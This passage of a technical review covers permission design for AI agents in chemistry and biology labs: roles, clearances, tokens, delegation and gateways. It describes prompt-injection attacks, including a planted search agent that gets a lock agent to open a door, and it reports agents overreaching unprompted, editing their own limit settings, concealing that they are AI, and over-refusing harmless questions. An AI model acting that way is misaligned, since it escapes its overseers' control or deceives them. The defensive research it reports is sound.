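Not much of this carries over directly to a laboratory. MiniScope needs a published table of scopes, and a typical quantum chemistry code has none. The number of operations a scope allows is also a poor measure of physical danger. A scope that can only open a gas valve would score 1, while one that reads twenty kinds of spectrum would score 20. Zhu and colleagues allow other scoring methods, but then somebody has to supply the scores, which amounts to labelling the tools.

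AgenTRIM, by contrast, has a language model label the tools, following a policy that the administrator can change. The labels then govern what the agent can use at each step:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, all the low-risk tools are available.
- If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it asked for, and a second language model judges each call against a summary of the task so far.
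- If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. Without attacks, the agent completed 77.1% of its tasks, up from 71.1%, though it took nearly twice as long. These are good results, but they depend partly on the second model. The filter alone grants any high-risk tool the agent requests, so the final safeguard is a probabilistic check.

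Betser and colleagues also mislabelled the tools on purpose. Many more attacks succeeded when every tool had the low-risk label, and the agent became much less useful when every tool had the high-risk one. Swapping the labels reduced both security and usefulness.

A sensible compromise, in keeping with fail-safe defaults, is to start every new tool at the highest risk level, let a language model draft the labels, and have a person approve any lower rating. If a service publishes its scopes, the administrator can derive the permissions from those instead.

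### Five places to narrow a permission

Leaving a tool out of a role is the bluntest way to limit it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identify five levels at which a system can narrow an agent's privilege. For a toxicity predictor, they might work like this:

- **Tool list.** The model sees the predictor only if the agent's role includes it.
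- **Call.** The enforcement point checks each call, and allows it only while an approved project is open.
- **Argument.** A call can contain at most 100 molecules.
- **Returned data.** The agent learns whether each molecule is above or below a safety threshold, but doesn't get the exact score.
- **Delegation.** If the agent passes part of the work to a helper agent, the helper can test ten molecules and do nothing else.

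Limits on the data a tool returns are easy to overlook but especially useful for dual-use tools. Someone screening drug candidates often needs only a yes or no, while exact scores would help someone trying to make a molecule more toxic.

OAuth scopes usually do not restrict the arguments of an operation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can authorize an operation such as starting a transfer, but does not restrict the agent to the transfer the user asked for. In a laboratory, such a scope would let an agent heat the reactor but would not limit the temperature.

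### Permissions on data instead of tools

Argument conditions become repetitive when several tools reach the same data. To keep an agent away from one project's unpublished results, a group might need one condition on the database query, another on the file reader and a third on the plotting program. Forgetting any one exposes the data. Progent, another permission system for agents, also has separate rules for each tool. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead.

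A permission in AC4A consists of a resource and an action. Resources form a tree, so the permission to read Year(2026)::Month(June) covers every day in June 2026. A chemistry group could similarly allow an agent to read Project(solvents)::Compound(?), where the question mark stands for any compound. When the agent makes a call, AC4A does three things:

1. It runs a function, supplied by the application, that turns the call and its arguments into a list of needed permissions.
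2. It subtracts the permissions that the agent already has.
3. It allows the call only if nothing remains.

Under AC4A, an agent that asks for calendar entries from 1 January to 15 February needs permission for all of those dates. If it has permission only for January, AC4A refuses the call because the February dates aren't covered. The same permissions apply to agents that use a web browser, where AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

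The evaluation consists of two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June couldn't read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one or read the credit card details until the user allowed it. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and didn't measure any rates, so the case studies show that the mechanism works but not how often it would block legitimate work.

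Sharma and Grossman consider upkeep the biggest practical limitation of AC4A. Someone has to write the function that maps calls to resources and revise it whenever the application changes. AC4A does not check the function's output. If the function lists only January for a call that also reads February, AC4A allows the call with permission for January alone.

A laboratory would sooner run into another limitation, which is that AC4A can't compare amounts. A rule such as "purchases under $200" therefore needs its own separate resource. Limits on temperature, voltage and computing time also compare amounts, so it would make sense to use AC4A's approach for data and ordinary conditions on tool arguments for quantities.

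### An example with ten tools

A hypothetical chemistry group has ten tools and wants agents for four kinds of work. It assigns level 1 to tools whose mistakes do little harm. Level 2 is for tools that reach confidential data, write records, use shared computing time or make sensitive predictions. Level 3 is for tools that have physical effects or pose serious dual-use hazards. Three levels are easy to remember, and InstrMCP, a system for laboratory instruments, also has three privilege modes.

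| Tool | Level | Computational chemist | Toxicologist | Route planner | Reactor operator | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 1 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Compound database | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Structure converter | 1 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Quantum chemistry code | 1 | Yes | – | – | – | 8 core-hours per call |
| Unpublished results | 2 | Yes | Yes | – | – | User's own projects |
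| Laboratory notebook | 2 | – | – | – | Yes | New entries only |
| Supercomputer jobs | 2 | Yes | – | – | – | 500 core-hours per day |
| Toxicity predictor | 2 | – | Yes | – | – | 100 molecules per call |
| Synthesis-route program | 3 | – | – | Yes | – | Approved targets |
| Heated reactor | 3 | – | – | – | Yes | 80 °C, 50 ml |

The computational chemist and toxicologist agents have clearance 2, and the other two have clearance 3. The condition on unpublished results works only if the system has verified who the user is.

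Clearances alone aren't enough, because an agent cleared for one tool can also use every tool at the same level or below. The reactor operator needs clearance 3 to heat a flask, and that clearance would let it use all ten tools, including the synthesis-route program. A single agent could then plan a synthesis and carry it out before anyone had looked at the plan. Moving the route program up to level 4 wouldn't help, because the route planner would need clearance 4 and could then run the reactor. With roles, the reactor operator gets only three tools, which don't include the route program. Bell and LaPadula's need-to-know categories would serve the same purpose.

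Permissions can be difficult to rank even for a single task. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, then searched for the smallest sets of permissions that would cover each task. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and cloud services, had at least two such sets, neither of which contained the other. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2%.

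One of the Google tasks is to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A group could grant the agent a BigQuery permission, which covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or a general read-only permission, which covers 565 operations, 61 of which Xu classed as changes. The BigQuery permission is the better choice if the group is more worried about leaks, because it covers fewer operations, but the read-only permission allows fewer changes and so is better if the group is more worried about damage.

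Suppose the chemistry group's computational chemist agent has to do the phenol calculation, which needs the compound database, the structure converter and the quantum chemistry code. The agent has clearance 2 because its other work includes supercomputer jobs.

| Scheme | Tools exposed | Tools needed | Unused tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Clearance alone | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Role and clearance | 5 | 3 | 2 |

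The two unused tools in the last row are the unpublished results and the supercomputer. If the group lowered the agent's clearance to 1 for this task, the agent would lose both and keep only the three tools it needs. With clearance 1 but no role, it would also have the literature search.

Counting tools ignores the differences between them. The agent has only two fewer tools in the second row than in the first, but the two it loses are the reactor and the route program.

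### Testing the roles against recorded tasks

Before enforcing the rules, the group can test them against a log of earlier tool calls. A program records whether the rules would have allowed each call, without running the tool again. The test is mainly for finding false denials, which are refusals of calls that a task legitimately needed.

Suppose the group replays 200 of the computational chemist's tasks and the rules refuse 12 calls. Eight are quantum chemistry calculations that ran slightly over the limit of eight core-hours, so the group raises the limit to ten. The other four are literature searches. Two of them had nothing to do with the task, and the user could have supplied the papers for the other two, so the group doesn't add the search tool to the role.

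The replay also shows which permissions nobody used. These are candidates for removal, although some rarely used tools, such as an emergency shutdown, have to stay.

A log records what an agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested often turned to a powerful tool when an ordinary one would have worked. A role copied from such an agent's log would grant access to powerful tools the agent didn't need. For each powerful tool in the log, someone should check whether a weaker one could have done the job.

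### How roles and labels go wrong

Roles tend to multiply. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) describes a document system that, in one version, needs 20 separate expert models for four roles and five clearance levels. Assigning clearances separately from roles avoids this, but projects can multiply roles too. The project should therefore go in a condition on the tool's arguments, not in a role such as "toxicologist, solvents project". Software can't easily reduce the number of roles later because, as Xu notes, finding the smallest set that reproduces existing permissions is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

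Roles also accumulate permissions over time. For example, an administrator may add supercomputer access to an agent's role for one urgent job, and nobody removes it afterward. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole lifetime. Every call the agent makes can be correctly authorized even though its role includes permissions it no longer needs.

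Permissions that build up during a single task seem to be a smaller problem. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services in which an agent picked the narrowest permission at each step. In about 99% of them, the agent finished with the smallest set of permissions that could have covered the whole workflow. The bigger risk is a permission that outlasts its task. By default, AC4A keeps permissions until someone removes them. An expiry date on every addition to a role would help.

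In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan makes a more ambitious proposal, in which a classifier would choose a subset of the role's tools for each task. Like Del Rosario and colleagues, Noyan would treat the role only as an upper limit, so the classifier's mistakes could never give the agent a tool from outside its role.

Some risk labels are too coarse to be useful. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu found a task that either of two level-4 permissions would cover, although one gives access to 355 operations and the other to 11. The scale is coarse in general. In Graph's two main modes, between 67% and 74% of the pairs of permissions that could cover the same task had the same level, as did 61% of the pairs in which one permission plainly contained the other.

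The remedy is to list what a tool can do next to its risk level. Xu asked six frontier models to choose among competing permissions. They picked the narrowest one 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each permission allowed. Human reviewers would probably benefit too, because "Level 3: heats up to 50 ml to 80 °C, can't be undone" is much more informative than "high risk".

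An accurate label can become wrong when the tool changes. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in seven agent frameworks that permissions already granted can persist after a tool's code changes. Each label should therefore apply only to the version of the tool that somebody reviewed. The administrator can record a cryptographic hash of the reviewed code, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. The enforcement point can then refuse any version with a different hash until someone has checked it.

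Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its schema. A hash of the tool's code also catches updates that leave the name, description and arguments unchanged. The group can't hash a tool on somebody else's server because it can't see the code there. It can instead run its own copy, or give the remote tool a risk level based on the worst its operator could make it do.

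## Establishing who is asking and passing permission on

The chemistry group lets an agent read unpublished results only from its user's own projects, so the results server has to identify the user. A separate program has to check the user's identity and supply it in a form that neither the user nor the agent can alter. A name in the tool call isn't enough, because the model writes the call and a prompt injection could make it write a different name.

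### How a token carries an identity

Permission is usually passed on as an access token, a short digital record issued by a login service. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a setup in which an authorization server establishes who the user is and what permissions they have granted, while the tool server checks whether the token is valid there and whether local policy allows the call.

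Suppose a chemist wants an agent to read her group's unpublished results:

1. The agent's client program contacts the results server and learns which authorization server to use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires tool servers to publish this information.
2. The chemist logs in to the authorization server, perhaps with her university account, and consents to the agent reading results on her behalf.
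3. The authorization server writes a token and signs it with a secret key.
4. When the model selects a tool, the client attaches the token to the request. The model never needs to see it.
5. The results server checks the signature with the authorization server's public key, then checks the token's contents.
6. It applies its own rules on roles, clearances and arguments, and allows or refuses the call.

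The token might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The university's authorization server |
| User | Chemist 417 |
| Agent | Computational chemist agent |
| User's role | Member of the solvents project |
| Audience (the server the token is for) | Results server |
| Scope | Read results |
| Expiry | 15:30 today |

If someone changes "solvents" to "catalysts", the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token. But a role inside a token can go out of date. If the chemist leaves the project at 15:00, her token still lists the project for another half hour. The server can avoid this by looking up her current role at every call, but each call then takes longer.

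A signature proves who issued the token but not who is presenting it. Anyone who steals a copy can use it until it expires, and the requests will look legitimate. This risk is one reason for the audience field. The Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool server to check that each token was meant for it, and forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service. Without these rules, the operator of an outside literature server could take the chemist's token and use it on the results server.

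Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so a tool server can follow the protocol without checking anyone's identity. A server that runs locally on the user's computer is supposed to get its credentials from its environment instead of through the protocol. An administrator therefore has to find out what each server checks.

### The user's permissions and the agent's

Once the server knows both the user *u* and the agent *a*, it should allow only what both of them may do:

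perms(*u*, *a*) = perms(*u*) ∩ perms(*a*)

clearance(*u*, *a*) = min(clearance(*u*), clearance(*a*))

Checking the user's permissions keeps the agent from becoming a confused deputy, but the agent's own permissions still matter when the user has broad access. A professor may be allowed to delete a project's raw data, but that is no reason to let a literature-reading agent delete it.

A shared service account, which is a single login that a program uses for all its users, breaks this rule. For example, a chemistry group's agent might use one account, "chem-agent", to reach the results server. The account can read every project, because the agent works for everyone, but it can't delete anything. When a student who belongs only to the solvents project asks for the catalyst results, the server checks the permissions of "chem-agent" and returns the data.

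Letting the agent log in as the user fixes that problem but creates another. If the professor's agent reads a paper with an injected instruction to delete the catalyst results, the server will obey, since the professor could have deleted them. Only the intersection handles all four of these requests correctly:

| Request | Shared account | User's identity alone | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's agent reads solvents results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
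| Student's agent reads catalyst results | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Professor's agent reads catalyst results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Professor's agent deletes catalyst results | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The shared account also spoils the server's log, where every entry names "chem-agent" and none names the person who asked.

Commercial products already offer something close to the intersection. In *permission aware access*, from the file-storage company Box, an agent acts under the identity of the user who authorized the connection, and an administrator sets scopes that limit what it can request. *Authentication for AI agents*, from the data-platform company Databricks, offers both a service account and the user's own identity, and recommends a separate service account for each application, with only the permissions the agent needs. A service account makes sense for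 work that isn't done for a particular user, such as checking a freezer's temperature overnight.

### Identity on scientific infrastructure

Research computing has a head start in identifying users, because universities and national laboratories already had to recognise each other's. Many of them use Globus, a service for logging in, moving data and running jobs at different institutions. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on Globus at Argonne National Laboratory, that lets researchers run language models on the laboratory's own computers. The same design would work for other scientific software.

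A researcher logs in through their home institution, and Globus Auth issues a token. As Globus explains, the user consents to a client program acting on their behalf within a limited scope. Each request to FIRST carries the token to a gateway, which validates the user's identity. The gateway uses Globus Groups for role-based access control so, for example, people on a sensitive project can use models that other users can't.

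Behind the gateway, FIRST can send requests to the cluster through a single shared account that belongs to the administrators. This is safer than "chem-agent" because the gateway has already checked the user, and ordinary users don't have the secret needed to contact the cluster directly. The cluster also runs only functions that administrators have registered. But if a request got past the gateway by mistake, the cluster would have no separate user identity to check.

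FIRST handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users in about ten months, so the arrangement is practical at a supercomputing centre. Those figures don't measure how well it would resist an attack.

In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), Pan, Chard and colleagues connected agents to Globus itself. Their MCP servers let an agent move files, search datasets and run code under the user's identity. In one case, an agent aligned protein sequences on a supercomputer at Argonne, copied the data to another at NERSC, a US computing centre, and built evolutionary trees at both. The servers handled authentication at each site.

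Hosting the servers remotely is difficult because they have to receive each user's tokens securely, renew them when they expire and ask for more scopes partway through a task. Pan and colleagues avoided this by running the servers locally, in the user's trusted environment, with a program that obtains extra scopes as needed. They describe hosting across institutions as an open challenge.

Running the servers locally keeps users apart, but it does less to limit the agent. FIRST accepts only registered functions, whereas the Globus Compute server lets an agent write a Python function and run it on a supercomputer. The agent can then do nearly anything there that the user's account can. If the program also obtains new scopes without asking anyone, the agent's own permissions hardly restrict it. A laboratory that copies this design should set a maximum scope for each agent and ask the user before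 adding to it.

### Passing permission between agents

An agent may give part of its task to another agent, and permissions should shrink at each handover. If *D*₁ is what the user delegates to the first agent, *D*₂ what that agent delegates to the second, and so on, then

perms(*u*) ⊇ *D*₁ ⊇ *D*₂ ⊇ *D*₃ …

and agent *k* can call only the tools in *D*ₖ ∩ perms(*k*). The limits on arguments and the expiry time should shrink too. An agent with permission to test 100 molecules by 17:00 could let a helper test ten by 16:00, but not 200 or by 18:00.

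It is better to let a coordinating agent pass on some permissions that it can't use itself. If agents could delegate only tools they can call, an agent coordinating the chemistry group's route planner and reactor operator would need access to both the synthesis-route program and the reactor, which would undo the separation between the two roles. For example, the user might authorize heating a flask to 60 °C, perhaps with a single-use approval token. The coordinator passes this authorization to the reactor operator, which can then heat the flask to 60 °C but no further, even though its role allows 80 °C. If the coordinator calls the reactor directly, the enforcement point blocks the call.

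Delegation also gives attackers a new route to powerful tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) demonstrates this with a web-search agent that a user installs from an outside source. Hidden instructions in the agent make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it obeys. In the same way, a downloaded literature agent in a laboratory could ask the reactor operator to start heating.

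Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy applies whatever an individual agent wants. It works as follows:

1. Someone labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. An agent is either trusted or unverified.
2. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result.
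3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent looks for forbidden paths in the graph. One policy forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.
4. SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user, depending on the policy.

In the door example, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, so SEAgent blocks the call. A check on the lock agent alone would have allowed it.

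On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the undefended rates ranged from about 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent reduced them all to zero. The checks took only a few milliseconds.

These results are very good for single agents, but Ji and colleagues tested attacks between agents only in a case study, because no large benchmark existed. They tested the usefulness of systems with several agents without the security policies, so the test couldn't reveal false denials. They also assumed that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to, which excludes the unprompted overreach that Yang and colleagues measured.

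SEAgent would need changes before a laboratory could use it. It allows any call that no policy matches, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. One of its policies also blocks sensitive actions that follow from untrusted information. On ordinary tasks, this caused only two false alarms, both when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. A research agent routinely reads outside papers and then runs calculations, so it could trigger false alarms more often. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop the two false alarms but also let through an injection hidden in a Wikipedia page.

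SEAgent also doesn't reduce anyone's permissions. It is best used alongside careful delegation, to catch dangerous paths that the individual permissions leave open.

### Clearance for dual-use biological tools

A research group usually knows its own members. A public server for a dual-use biological tool gets requests from strangers, and has to decide how much to find out about them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, propose that the answer should depend on both the tool's risk and the kind of access:

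| Tool's risk level | Who can download the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

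A model that predicts whether two proteins interact would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data would be at level 4.

The hosted version has looser requirements because the host can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place, whereas someone with the full model can remove those safeguards. Even a count of queries may reveal unusual use.

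Each step up requires more checking. To confirm an affiliation, the host might only need to run an automated email check and look at the person's institution. To establish a reason, the host could hold a video call or check a government ID, and look for publications. For a specific project, it could ask for grant documents and contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello developed these suggestions through interviews and a workshop with experts, but the framework has not been tested. It covers only software, and they note that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

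The most serious objection is that these checks would shut out legitimate researchers. A new institute or community laboratory may lack the recognisable email domain, grants office and widely published staff that an established university has. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against such groups, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a human, rather than automated checks, to judge applications.

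Their main reply is that open software can still be inaccessible. Researchers can do little with a downloaded model if they lack powerful computers or the expertise to run it, while a hosted version provides the computing and is easier to operate. Managed access could therefore reach more people than an open release, especially if it is free or cheap.

This is persuasive for people who only want to run a model, but less so for those who need to inspect or rebuild it. Some hosted services do let users fine-tune a model on their own data. The fairest checks take the most work because someone has to read each unusual application. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for shared platforms, since a small group of developers would struggle to do this for years.

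### When credentials should not be enough

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, built a working version of several of NTI's ideas, including managed access. Their software checks an agent's plan to edit a genome before the plan goes to DNA synthesis. It examines such things as the inserted gene, its location and whether the change is heritable, and then returns a verdict of allow, flag or refuse. What happens next depends on the user's access tier:

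| Verdict | Unverified or declared user | Verified or credentialed user |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Release the plan | Release the plan |
| Flag | Hold the plan | Send it for review |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the software has low confidence in an "allow", it moves the verdict up one step. A signed record then ties the verdict to the exact plan, so an agent can't get approval for one design and submit another.

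The last row limits the damage from a stolen or fraudulent credential, because no tier overrides a refusal. It also blocks legitimate researchers when the software refuses wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, the software refuses a plan to create BCR-ABL1, a gene fusion that causes leukaemia. Cancer researchers create this fusion in cells to study the disease, and under this table no credential would let them proceed.

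BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans in testing, but 280 of them were the same plan with different gene names. Ali and colleagues calculate that the true refusal rate could be as high as 1% if all the plans count as independent, or 63% if only their three underlying templates do. They also leave issuing credentials to someone else, and the software can connect to a verification service but doesn't include one.

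### Why verification is hard

*BioTIER*, by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), applies similar tiers to the biology questions that language models answer. They recommend that models refuse the most dangerous questions from nearly everyone, answer a middle tier only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and answer ordinary questions for anybody.

A model that can't verify who is asking has to treat all its users alike. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 542 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that general users shouldn't get answers to, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the restricted questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose by 28 percentage points between May and July.

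Verified access could spare legitimate scientists many of these refusals, but Marshall and colleagues name several obstacles. People share credentials, so a token can correctly identify a professor's account while a visiting student is typing. Requiring a second factor, such as a code on the professor's phone, makes casual sharing harder, though the professor can still read out the code. Applicants may also fake an identity or affiliation, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise their researchers.

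Intent is even harder to establish, because a token can't contain it. NTI's check of project plans comes closest, but it establishes only that a plausible project exists. A scientist with a real grant could use the same access for something else. This is a good reason to limit a clearance even after careful vetting, such as with a cap on queries or an expiry date at the end of the project.

### Copies beyond the server's reach

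None of these checks applies to someone who runs their own copy of a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source. Another study it cites found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

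Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so managed access is mostly useful for tools they haven't released yet. It can still make an open tool less convenient to misuse, since a person without much computing power or expertise may depend on a hosted version.

In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (July 2026), Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND found that barriers built into every copy of a tool to block AI agents were ineffective against current agents. This was largely because several leading models misrepresented or concealed that they were AI systems. A tool server should therefore treat an agent's description of itself like any other text from a model, and rely on a credential that the agent can't write.

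## Where to enforce the rules

A credential helps only if some program checks it before the tool runs. An administrator can put the rules in five places between the model and the tool, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Where the rule sits | What it stops | What defeats it | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Many forbidden calls by a cooperative model | Injected text, persuasive users, unexpected wording | Space in the model's context |
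| Shorter tool list | Choosing a tool the model can't see | A call that names the hidden tool anyway | Keeping the tools' labels up to date |
| Check at a gateway | Forbidden calls and arguments that pass through it | Any route around it, and faults in its code | Usually milliseconds per call, plus upkeep |
| Withheld credentials | Direct contact with the service | A copy of the credential left somewhere else | Storing and renewing credentials safely |
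| Refusal by the tool's own service | Forbidden requests by any route | Shared accounts and overly broad permissions | Separate rules in every service |

A prompt isn't strictly an enforcement point because it can't refuse anything, but developers often use one as if it were.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to list its permitted tools in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies and recommends a hard mechanism wherever one is available.

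Such rules can fail even when nobody is attacking. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied an agent that can edit its own settings, including some that limit it, such as where it may write files and who can contact it. Some requests named a forbidden change directly. Others only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, which the agent could most easily achieve by changing a forbidden setting. These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna, a frontier model:

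| Prompt | Forbidden changes when the request named the setting | Forbidden changes when the request described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Forbids six settings by name | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Forbids six effects, without naming settings | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests that used similar wording. Using both together reduced the forbidden changes to 4 of 36, from 12 of 36 with no prohibition in the same run. These rates are rough because there were only six requests of each type, but the pattern suggests that a prompt that forbids raising a reactor's temperature setpoint might not stop an agent from doing so when a chemist asks it to speed up a reaction.

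Some rules also depend on facts that the model doesn't have, such as whether a compound belongs to a confidential project. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that, in risky cases of this kind, putting the policy in the prompt reduced the violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the policy in the prompt, the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and concludes that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor.

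### Hiding tools from the model

If a tool isn't on the model's list, the model is much less likely to try to use it. A shorter list can also help the model choose the right one. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways, which are programs that sit between an agent and its tool servers, and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to the agent's environment. Some gateways showed the agent every tool, while others had it search for the tools it needed.

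Agents using GPT-5.1 did better overall when they saw the full list of tools, while those using the stronger GPT-5.4 did better by searching for tools once there were many irrelevant ones. Searching also made indirect attacks less successful with both models, almost entirely by protecting against malicious tools. But these gateways let the agent search for any tool, so the experiment measured the effect of a shorter list, not permissions.

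The list can also change during a task. In Del Rosario and colleagues' design, each step has only its own tool, and a planner writes all the steps before the agent reads any outside material. An injected instruction can then corrupt the data in a step but can't add a new step.

Hiding a tool from the model doesn't block calls to it, because the model might still find the tool's name in a manual, an old conversation or a prompt injection.

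### A test of prompts against filtering

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) gives the most direct comparison of these methods. Uppala collected descriptions of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each tool with a domain, such as payments or analytics. An agent's role determined which domains' tools it could use.

Uppala then wrote 200 adversarial tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent wasn't allowed to use. In one, the user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and orders it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. For each task, the model had to choose one tool from the 71 to 182 it was given. The unauthorized invocation rate is the share of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool.

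| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt in the middle column also forbade all other tools, "regardless of how the task is framed". It helped Llama enormously and Qwen only a little. There were 50 tasks of each of four kinds:

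- **Direct requests** name the forbidden operation. With the prompt, the models chose forbidden tools in 6% to 34% of these tasks.
- **Indirect requests** only imply it. Qwen's rate here was 58% with the prompt, slightly higher than its 52% without.
- **False claims of authority**, such as the CFO's, fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 96% of tasks without guidance and 22% with the prompt.
- **Two-step requests** begin with something harmless. With the prompt, Llama and Claude never chose a forbidden tool in these tasks, but Qwen did in 22%.

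The zeros in the last column are true by construction, as Uppala says, because every forbidden tool was removed from the list before the models chose from it. They show only that the filter worked as designed. The informative results are in the other two columns.

Those results are specific to the models and setup. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small open models from 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the small, inexpensive member of its family, although Uppala calls it a frontier model. Uppala also tried only one wording of the prompt.

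Forcing the models to choose a tool probably raised the rates too, because a model couldn't decline or ask a question. In a separate test where the models didn't have to call a tool, Uppala gave them 100 requests that they couldn't satisfy with their permitted tools. With the permitted tools listed in the prompt, Claude made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. With filtering, the figures were 99%, 86% and 29%. These results suggest that Claude would often have declined the 200 adversarial tasks if it could, although the two tests used different requests.

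Uppala also tested 140 legitimate requests with free tool choice, to see whether filtering got in the way:

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% completed | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% completed | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% completed | 19.3% | 18.6% |

Filtering helped Llama, hurt Qwen and made little difference to Claude. The gateway never refused a permitted call, so Qwen's losses came from how the model responded to a shorter tool list. Filtering made Qwen much more likely to call no tool when it couldn't satisfy a request, and may also have made it too reluctant to call tools for legitimate requests. Claude's low scores in all three conditions are harder to explain, and they make its results a weak test of usefulness.

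The threat model assumes that the agent's identity token is genuine and the list of tools is trustworthy. It leaves out stolen signing keys, malicious tool descriptions and delegation to another agent with broader permissions. The gateway also controls access by domain, so it would let a payments agent issue a refund of any size. None of the tools was scientific, but a chemistry group could sort its tools in much the same way.

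### Checking each call at a gateway

A gateway should filter the list and then check every call separately. Uppala's gateway does both. This short version also applies the combined rule for roles, clearances and arguments, and checks the user as well as the agent:

```
list_tools(token):
    user, agent = verify(token)
    return every tool t where permitted(user, agent, t)

call_tool(token, name, args):
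    user, agent = verify(token)
    t = find_tool(name)
    if not permitted(user, agent, t):      refuse
    if not conditions_met(t, user, args):  refuse
    return run(t, args)

permitted(user, agent, t):
    return t is in the user's permissions
       and t is in the agent's active roles
       and min(user.clearance, agent.clearance) >= t.level

on any error: refuse
```

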